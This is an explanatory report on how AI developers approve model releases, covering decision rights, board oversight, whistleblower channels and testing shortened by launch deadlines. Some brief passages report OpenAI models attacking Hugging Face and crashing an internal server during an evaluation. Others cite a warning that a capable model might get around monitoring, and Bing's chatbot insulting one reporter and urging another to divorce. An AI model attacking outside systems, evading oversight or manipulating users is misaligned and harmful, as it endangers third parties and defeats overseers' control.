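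In its notes on version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it considers this appropriate. Under the current policy, it would also "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the duty does not cover. Whether it pauses now depends on the approvers' judgment, where it previously depended on a rule. Anthropic's managers have less freedom than OpenAI's to change the rules, since they can only propose amendments and the board has to approve them.

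### The decision rights compared

| | OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | Anthropic, policy version 3.4 of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | In-house specialists, with comments from other staff and usually from outside experts |
| Who appoints the advisers | Chief executive or delegate | Not specified |
| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
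| What the board can do | Reverse a decision or order a different course | Approve or refuse a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, together with the trust |
| Who approves changes to the rules | Chief executive or delegate, subject to reversal by the board | Board, after consulting the trust |
| What the public sees | Scope of testing, capability results and reasons for major launches | Risk Reports every three to six months, with redactions |
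| What staff see | A summary on request | Unredacted reports for at least 200 employees, lightly redacted ones for all staff with regular clearance |

Other large developers described their approvals more briefly in the frameworks they published in 2025. Microsoft gave the final decision to executive officers responsible for its AI governance, or their delegates, who would act on a recommendation that the model's benefits outweighed its remaining risk. Google DeepMind used committees, and a corporate governance body had to find the safety case adequate before a model that had reached one of the company's thresholds could be generally released. Meta left the final judgment to senior decision-makers. xAI planned to make a named "risk owner" responsible for each main area of danger. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 versions may not describe how they approve models now.

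A committee like Google DeepMind's makes it harder for one executive to push a launch through, but it can make it harder to tell who was responsible for a bad decision. All four arrangements keep the decision inside the company.

### Changes at OpenAI in 2026

The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) relayed the report on 17 August in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, and noted that it came weeks after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. The next day an OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin's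 outlet, The Next Web, added the response to the article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publication. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Both sides describe senior people in charge of separate subjects. They disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a Preparedness team, which is partly a question of naming. Constantin's more substantial criticism was that no single team now had the whole picture. That could matter because some dangers come from a combination of abilities. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model that is good at hacking and can also act on its own for long periods might get around the company's monitoring, which would weaken the company's ability to track every other risk. Unless the head of safety's office combines the evidence, the Safety Advisory Group now has to do it.

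But the reorganisation did not change who approves a launch. The 2023 framework gave the Preparedness team a formal role in the process, while the 2025 version does not assign it one by name. A weaker team could still give the approver worse evidence.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company thought the document, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI promised to involve outside organisations in the revision. At the time, it did not announce whether the new version would change the advisory group, the chief executive's role or the board's power to reverse decisions.

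OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its framework by mid-November 2026. It rated Astra as Critical on 1 September under the existing framework. On 18 November it published a long statement on how it manages risk from training to release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of that statement, mentions safety cases that require stronger evidence of a model's alignment throughout training, and OpenAI's admission that such measures slow releases. The safety cases add to the evidence that a model needs before approval, but the summary does not mention a new approver.

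OpenAI's 2025 decision rights seem to be still in force. In May 2026 the company published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, and referred readers back to Appendix B for details of how it governs deployment. The new document makes an Irish subsidiary responsible for compliance in the EU, with that subsidiary's board overseeing risk there.

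Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company also planned a Frontier Risk Council, which would bring experienced outside cyber defenders and security practitioners into close contact with its teams. The council would be advisory, like the Safety Advisory Group.

### How an employee's objection travels

An OpenAI employee who has run biology tests on a new model and thinks its safeguards are too weak can start by getting the objection into the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group. If the group agrees, it can recommend stronger safeguards. If it doesn't, or if the chief executive overrules it, the employee can ask for a summary of the recommendation and use the company's Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to track and investigate reports of possible violations and to take corrective action when it substantiates them, but it does not promise to hold the launch in the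 meantime.

Anthropic describes its reporting channel in more detail. Staff can report anonymously or by name, and can choose between recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not, and Anthropic must tell it promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. The policy also promises protection from retaliation. In March 2026, Anthropic posted an update that added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation before they report it.

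These channels work best when a rule has been broken. If an employee reports that the company skipped a required test, an investigator can check the records. Employees have a much harder case to make if the approvers followed every step but accepted too much risk, because both companies give approvers the right to make that judgment. OpenAI's policy is a little broader because it accepts concerns about how the company implements its framework, but a complaint about accepting too much risk would still ask the company to investigate a decision its chief executive was entitled to make.

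In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because those protections focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism over risks, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public if those processes failed.

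Under its current policy, Anthropic will not impose non-disparagement clauses that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer must leave them free to disclose that the clause exists. But the reporting channels listed in the policy all lead to people inside the company or on its board, not to a regulator or an independent body.

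California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some employees a protected way to raise concerns outside the company. They may go to the state's attorney general or federal authorities, as well as to someone in the company with authority to investigate. The law protects employees who reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no rule has been broken. But it covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection is therefore broader in one way and narrower in another than in the summary by TensorFeed, a website that tracks AI news, which describes explicit protection for employees who raise concerns about whether a developer is complying with its framework. Our biology tester would probably qualify under the statute, but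 an engineer on the product team who noticed the same problem might not.

The law protects an employee who objects to the release of a model, but it does not suspend the launch. If the company goes ahead, the employee's best hope is that the board, a regulator or the public will take up the objection, and by then the model may already be available.

### One accountable approver, and who picks the advisers

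There are good reasons to let one senior person decide. Somebody has to weigh a biological risk against a cyber risk, and both against the model's benefits, and a specialist in one field may be badly placed to do so. A chief executive can also act on the decision, by moving staff to safeguards or giving up computing power. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI required new monitoring that, according to The Next Web, used roughly 20% extra computing power. An advisory group could recommend such monitoring but couldn't make the rest of the company accept it. Having one named person accept the residual risk also makes clear who is to blame if things go wrong.

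That last argument is weaker in practice because OpenAI's approver may be an unnamed delegate, and the public may never learn what the advisers recommended. Accountability to the board is more realistic, if the board knows enough to ask about the decision.

People who know a system well can still misjudge it. The model that broke into Hugging Face was running without the monitoring that OpenAI now requires. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's staff were better placed than any outsider to make that estimate. This is one case, and outsiders might have made the same mistake, but it shows why an approver needs advisers who are willing to disagree.

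The main objection is that the chief executive is also responsible for revenue. The cost of delaying a model is immediate and visible, and it is easy to discount a catastrophe that the delay might have prevented. California made a version of this charge when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges the company has an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The allegation concerns the company's culture in general rather than any particular approval under Appendix B. The conflict of interest exists whether or not the state wins, but it does not make every decision a bad one. OpenAI's leaders did pause some training in August at considerable cost.

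Figures on how often the companies' approvers had overruled their advisers would help readers judge how serious the problem is, but neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy requires the companies to publish them. The figures would still be hard to interpret, because advisers who expect to be overruled may soften their recommendations. A record with no disagreements could therefore result from timid advice as well as from excellent decisions.

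The case for a single approver still holds if someone else chooses that person's advisers. OpenAI's board could appoint the Safety Advisory Group and its chair, for terms that the chief executive could not cut short, and the chief executive would still have the final say on launches. The 2023 requirement to consult the board was a small step in that direction. Removing it made the advisers more dependent on the chief executive, without making the chief executive more knowledgeable or accountable.

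## Board oversight, and launches the board was not told about

If OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overrules the Safety Advisory Group, the board of directors can reverse his decision, and he cannot appeal. The board has this authority because it can hire and dismiss the chief executive. Altman gave a reason for such a check when he testified in May 2026. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), he said the company's co-founders felt that no single person should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the work people do.

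Directors usually have other jobs and meet only occasionally. They can't stop a launch they don't hear about beforehand, or question safety evidence that neither they nor their own staff understand. Directors who depend on the chief executive, or whose other companies do business with the developer, may be reluctant to ask hard questions. Even well-informed, independent directors have to be willing to delay a product the rest of the company wants to release.

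Much of what is known about OpenAI's board comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018. He sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. Several former directors and executives testified about launches they thought the company had handled badly.

### ChatGPT: a director sees it on Twitter

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, then a director, testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, reported that this didn't surprise her because she was used to the board not being very informed. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported that her testimony covered a routine failure to inform directors about major developments.

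Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, similarly testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Both witnesses had reasons to be critical. Toner had voted to fire Altman in 2023, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But Toner had told the same story on a podcast in May 2024, well before the trial.

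Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, said in a statement responding to the podcast that the company was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting these issues. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety. His reply did not address how directors had learned about ChatGPT.

Management may not have thought the launch needed the board's attention. ChatGPT used a model from a family that OpenAI already offered to developers, and the company presented it as a research preview. Few boards approve every new interface to an existing product. Toner's account shows that the directors relied on management to decide which launches were important enough to mention, and that management did not mention ChatGPT, the product that made the company famous. The account does not show that OpenAI released an unsafe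 model or skipped a required review.

### Microsoft's test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed their most capable models before release. It was not a board of directors, but it was supposed to approve a new model before people outside the two companies could use it.

In June 2024, Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times that Microsoft had bypassed its joint board with OpenAI. His source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the open letter on the right to warn. Kokotajlo said Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022, and that he had been told the board had not approved the test. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. About a week later, Microsoft reversed its denial and confirmed that a small test had included results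 from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. It also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

Kokotajlo's claim was second-hand, so Microsoft's correction is much better evidence than the original report. The company had no obvious reason to contradict itself unless the claim was true. Its admission shows a weakness in a joint review, because Microsoft already had a copy of the model and could start a test whether or not the reviewers had met. The admission does not show that the test hurt anyone.

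The test came up again at the 2026 trial, where Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former member of an OpenAI team that worked on the risks of AGI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* described the India deployment as one of the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

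### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The best-documented dispute about the Deployment Safety Board concerns a model it did review. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her a new model did not need to go before the joint board. He said this was the view of the legal department, which Jason Kwon headed. The lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, and Murati answered, "No." She had checked with Kwon and found that he and Altman were saying different things. To be safe, she made sure the model went through review anyway.

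*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, citing the New Yorker, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. Tasha McCauley, another former director, also testified that Altman had been dishonest about the legal department's position on GPT-4 Turbo.

Murati was well placed to know what Altman had told her. She wasn't simply his opponent, since she wanted him to stay on as chief executive in 2023 and pressed the directors to explain more fully why they had fired him. However, she has since co-founded an AI company. She also called the difference between Altman and Kwon a "misalignment", which could describe a misunderstanding between the two men.

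At the trial, Musk's side made the stronger allegation that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review at all. Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe (reported by Piedmont Exedra). His principle is reasonable, because a company that skips a review and gets lucky may skip the next one too. But Murati's testimony contradicts the assumption. If she is right, Altman made a false statement about whether a review was necessary, and an executive who checked his statement prevented the company from skipping the review.

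OpenAI's general response to the lawsuit was that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor to xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Those claims concerned OpenAI's move away from its origins as a charity, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled Murati about the review.

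### The limits of firing the chief executive

In November 2023 the directors used their strongest power and dismissed Altman. They announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Toner testified that they acted because of a pattern of behaviour, not any one event. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

Altman returned within days. Murati testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" without him. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Campbell worried that the new directors had less safety experience than the people they replaced.

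A board can have an undisputed legal right to remove a chief executive and still be unable to make the removal last if staff and investors side with the chief executive. Dismissal is also a drastic response to a bad release decision, and directors who only want two more weeks of testing are unlikely to fire anyone to get them. They need a power over individual launches that they can use without first winning a fight for control of the company.

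### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in late May 2024. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, noted that this came weeks after the company dismantled its long-term AI safety team. Altman led the committee with the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. CIO Dive also listed four senior employees as members, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board.

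In this form, the committee could not provide much of a check. Altman helped lead it as it assessed his own company's procedures, half of its members worked under him, and it could only make recommendations.

On 16 September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board, as the committee had proposed. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, the retired general Paul Nakasone was the fourth member, and Altman left. Under the new arrangement, described in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until the company has dealt with its safety concerns. It also gets regular reports on current models, including findings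 from monitoring after release. By 16 September the committee had reviewed the launch criteria and test results for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

This dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest. It did less to improve the flow of information, because the committee still gets its briefings from the leaders whose launch it is judging. OpenAI did promise regular contact with its safety and security teams, so the committee might hear about problems the leaders left out. The committee's involvement is also tied to "major" releases. If management still decides which releases count as major, a launch that looks as minor as ChatGPT did in 2022 could go ahead without a briefing.

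### The terms agreed with Delaware and California

In October 2025 OpenAI converted its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The original nonprofit kept control of the company and can appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, had spent months reviewing the plan. They agreed not to object in return for safety commitments, several of which concern the committee.

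Until then the committee's powers had depended on a resolution of OpenAI's own board. California Attorney General (2025) set them out in a signed memorandum, and Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists closely matching terms:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and not to the company. Under a contract between the two, it has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
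- It can require safeguards, and can go as far as halting a release, even if the model is below the risk thresholds that would normally prevent one.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board only, but can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same information on safety as the company's directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.

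The second term is broad because the committee's work extends beyond the severe harms in the Preparedness Framework. In an Associated Press interview carried in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter said this work covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not just existential dangers. The article gives a chatbot that harms people's mental health as an example of something the committee could stop.

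Kolter also said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But they added someone outside the company who can enforce those powers, because disputes under the California memorandum go to a court in San Francisco. The nonprofit can still make material changes to the committee's authority without the attorney general's permission, though it must give advance notice. OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right, so the public cannot see how it defines an action "relating to safety and security".

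Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was much more sceptical, but he was judging what the nonprofit had done so far, not what the committee would be entitled to do. He said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

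### Two requests for delay

The public had little evidence on Weissman's point at first. In the interview with the Associated Press shortly after the agreements, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes, because its proceedings were confidential.

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" (Lopatto and Field, 2026). Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, quotes more of the transcript. Kolter added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information or data before its final review, and that these requests had also delayed models. He said the committee had met no pushback.

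This is the only public evidence that a board committee at a leading AI developer has delayed a release. It is fairly good evidence, since Kolter leads the committee and testified under oath, and it answers the strongest version of Weissman's criticism. But he also has an interest in the committee looking effective. He did not name the two models, and there appears to be no public record of what was wrong with them, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. There also appears to be no record of a board committee refusing a release outright or withdrawing a model after launch.

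The lack of pushback could mean that management accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee asked for short delays that did the company little harm. The less formal delays may be just as important, because a committee that won't finish its review until it has seen the data can hold up a launch without a confrontation. OpenAI denied its internal advisers this option when it ruled that they could not "filibuster".

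OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but that decision cannot be credited to the committee. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* does not mention the committee. The committee may have been involved, but the public explanation so far is that managers held back their own model.

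### Independence and staff

The committee's chair, Kolter, is more independent than its other members. When the restructuring took effect, he was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board, so his three colleagues on the committee had duties to both bodies. They are supposed to ignore shareholders' interests when they deal with safety, but may discuss revenue the next week as directors of the company.

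OpenAI promised the attorneys general that within a year at least one more director would serve on the nonprofit's board alone. As of September 2026, with the deadline about a month away, Not For Private Gain found that the company had not named one. The two new directors it had appointed, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

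The committee also seems to have no staff of its own. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but they work for the company, and their managers report to the chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated at the trial that the nonprofit employed no one for safety research. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

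His answer was about research, and a committee can oversee a launch without running experiments. But part-time directors with no analysts have to rely on the company's account of its own tests. They may spot a gap in a presentation, and Kolter has the expertise to do so. They are much less likely to find a problem the presentation leaves out.

OpenAI could fix this quickly. Under the California memorandum, the company must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. So if the committee still has no analysts, the most likely explanation is that the directors have not insisted on them. The committee would need to hire at least a few people itself, because employees borrowed from the company would eventually return to managers whose launches they had criticised.

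The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why board oversight matters before release as well. The committee's authority covers the development of models as well as their deployment. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the company's own evaluations on 27 June, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, staff repaired it and resumed cyber testing three days later. The advocacy groups could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. That is an appropriate role, but the committee could have done more good in June if it knew about the suspicious activity then.

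### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023 Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of five people with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and that number was to grow in stages to a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors, so neither the chief executive nor the investors can appoint allies to it. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

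The trust has little direct power over a release. Management informs it after making the decision, and needs its approval only for a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk.

In every other case, trustees who think a model is too dangerous can complain to management or use their votes to change the board. New directors could then instruct or replace the chief executive. Over several years, this could change how Anthropic approves models, but it's far too slow to stop a launch planned for next week. It also has the same drawback as OpenAI's attempt to remove Altman. There appears to be no public case of the trust blocking or delaying a model.

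The trustees are better protected from commercial pressure than most of OpenAI's committee, whose members also help run the business. But OpenAI's committee can stop an individual launch, which the trust usually cannot do. Anthropic could give its trustees the same power by briefing them before each major release and letting them delay it. It would not need to change how it chooses them.

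## How launch dates, press events and investors affect approval

Companies often choose a launch date before their reviewers have seen the finished model. By the time reviewers see it, a company may have promised the model to customers, booked a venue or invited the press. Each commitment makes a delay more expensive but gives the final approver no evidence about whether the model is safe.

### How a fixed date squeezes a review

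Suppose a company plans to finish training a model eight weeks before launch, leaving six weeks for tests and two for its advisers to study the results. Training then overruns by five weeks. If the launch date doesn't move, three weeks remain for both jobs. The safety staff didn't cause the delay, but they lose all five weeks because their work comes last.

Testers can save time by starting on a checkpoint, a version of the model from before training ends, but the results may not hold for the version that customers get. They can also drop the slowest tests, often the ones that need human experts. Either choice may be sensible, but it leaves the final approver with weaker evidence.

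In practice, a launch goes ahead unless someone objects, so reviewers who want another month, not the launch's supporters, have to make a case. They have to base it on whatever a short test turned up, and the less time they have, the less likely they are to find a problem that would justify a delay. Short testing therefore makes a delay harder to argue for, even though weaker evidence should make approvers more cautious.

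Launch pressure can also affect a review without shortening it. A manager may soften the reviewers' findings before decision-makers read them, as reporters alleged about Google's chatbot Bard. A company in a hurry may also skip the review. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the joint Deployment Safety Board, though there is no public evidence that a deadline was the reason.

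These problems need different remedies. A minimum testing period would prevent rushed tests, but it would not help reviewers whose conclusions a manager rewrites. Those reviewers need a way to send their original assessment directly to the final approver. The best protection against skipped reviews is probably technical, such as software that blocks outside access to a model until someone has recorded the sign-off.

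### GPT-4o: one week of tests

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework it had published the previous December. In July the Washington Post reported that some safety staff had felt pressured to rush the tests because the company's leaders had already set a May launch date. The Post did not report that the leaders chose the date to get ahead of Google, so that is only a possible motive.

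According to the Post's article, which the Sun Journal republished, a representative of the Preparedness team realised in April that time would be short. He and company leaders, including Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

In the last few weeks the team did practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could begin as soon as the model was ready. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. Before the tests began, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices. The tests took one week, despite complaints from staff.

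The Post's main sources were three people who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. One said, "We basically failed at the process." Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI would allow more time in future. The Preparedness representative thought a week had been enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed".

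OpenAI therefore confirmed the central fact and disputed only whether it mattered. It may have had little effect on the result, since even the unhappy employees expected GPT-4o to pass. The party is weak evidence because OpenAI could have cancelled it. The warning to the Safety Advisory Group is more worrying, because the group can only give advice, and good advice takes time to prepare.

The single week covered only the tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes a much longer effort by more than 100 outside testers, who had access to various versions of the model from early March to late June. However, their work after 13 May came too late to influence the decision to launch. OpenAI also held back some features, including the new voice function, which The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported had been delayed until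 the autumn because of continuing safety tests.

The fallback plan set the date but left the choice of model open, so testers could have rejected the new version without cancelling the event. This makes it much easier for a reviewer to object. The plan requires an older version that is good enough to launch and has passed comparable tests. A company that updates its models often will usually have one.

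On 21 May, eight days after the launch, OpenAI promised "additional time for safety testing before major launches". The promise came well before the Post's article, so the company had apparently recognised the problem without press criticism.

### Bard: a changed risk assessment

ChatGPT's success in late 2022 alarmed Google. In December, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and became more willing to take risks, according to a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and 18 current and former employees. Insurance Journal carried the full report as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

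That month Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, told its members that faster releases might require compromises. Google scored products on their readiness for launch in several categories. A product still had to score 100% on child safety, but she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness, meaning the reduction of bias. Lowering a pass mark, like rewriting a review's findings, can change the result of the review.

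A New York Times article, which Communications Today ran as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, describes another meeting from this period. Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told research and safety executives that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was pushing hard to release the company's AI. In a recording the Times reviewed, Gennai summarised Walker's message as "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line." She also said some of the executives had insisted on maintaining safety standards.

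Pichai then promised on an earnings call that Google would release its latest AI "very soon", and the company announced Bard about a week later, on 6 February 2023 (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). Google held a press event in Paris on 8 February, the day after Microsoft showed its own chatbot. Staff called the Bard announcement "rushed" and "botched", according to a CNBC report relayed in gHacks' *Google employees criticize Bard's botched announcement*. Some blamed Pichai for raising expectations that their colleagues in Paris could not meet. Bard made an error in its launch material, and Google's shares fell.

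Google asked about 80,000 employees to try Bard before release, according to Futurism. One employee reported that Bard's instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Another wrote in February, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk assessment that recommended blocking Bard's release. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March and called it an experiment.

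Gennai disputed this account. She told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She had passed the expanded analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority.

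Both sides agree that Gennai changed the document before it reached the people who decided. If her account of the rules is right, she followed procedure when she removed the recommendation. But the procedure was bad, because the senior leaders may have read a list of risks without learning that the specialists who wrote it thought Bard wasn't ready. Gennai said the reviewers had no say because Bard was an experiment. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders also hoped the public would forgive the product's flaws if it was called an experiment.

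There is no evidence that the Paris event shortened the reviewers' work, since the release came six weeks later. But by the time they gave their opinion, Google could no longer follow it without publicly reversing its announcement.

### Bing: a launch and its aftermath

Microsoft presented its new Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot based on OpenAI's technology, on 7 February 2023. The Times reported that ethicists and other Microsoft employees had put their concerns in writing roughly ten months before Google's reviewers raised theirs. They warned that such a chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Some staff thought it was a particularly bad idea to put a chatbot that sometimes gave false answers into a search engine.

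The ethics staff lost influence as the launch approached. In October Microsoft moved most members of its Ethics and Society team to other groups, and the few who remained joined daily meetings with the Bing team. Three people involved said ethics experts could not get answers about what data OpenAI had used. Five current and former employees said Microsoft did not consistently enforce its own rules on responsible AI.

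After the launch, Bing's chatbot compared one reporter to Hitler and tried to persuade another to divorce his wife. Fortune (2023) mentioned both exchanges in a review that found that Bard was tamer. Journalists also found several mistakes in Microsoft's launch demonstration. In March, Microsoft laid off the rest of its Ethics and Society team.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that experts from across the company had worked on Bing, that key people had access to the training data, and that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. She said six years of work on responsible AI had let Microsoft "move nimbly and thoughtfully". Microsoft had also limited the initial release and built filters against hate speech.

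In March, after Microsoft had launched its chatbot in February, the company executive Sam Schillace wrote in an email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems that could be fixed later. He added that the difference between winning and losing is sometimes "measured in weeks". The email is the most quoted evidence against Microsoft and shows how at least one senior manager thought about speed and safety, but it cannot have affected the decision to launch. The Times established that Microsoft launched despite its ethics staff's concerns, but not that the date of the event cut any test short. The chatbot's hostile messages suggest that its tests missed something, although a longer review might have missed it too.

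### OpenAI's testing time in 2025

Less than a year after OpenAI promised more time for safety tests, the Financial Times reported that it was allowing less. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) described the change as a cut from months to days. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, who described less thorough tests with fewer resources.

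The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that GPT-4 went through six months of testing, while testers of the new reasoning model o3 had only days. Sources cited in the article thought OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One person who knew about the o3 tests told the Financial Times, as quoted by Windows Central, that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster", and called this "reckless".

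The shorter testing time could affect results. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) noted that testers had discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models to test whether someone could misuse them, for example to develop biological weapons, but the Financial Times found that it had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee criticised the company for testing checkpoints instead of the final versions.

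OpenAI did not deny that the tests had become shorter. It said that automation had made them more efficient, and that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning tests and that its approach followed best practice.

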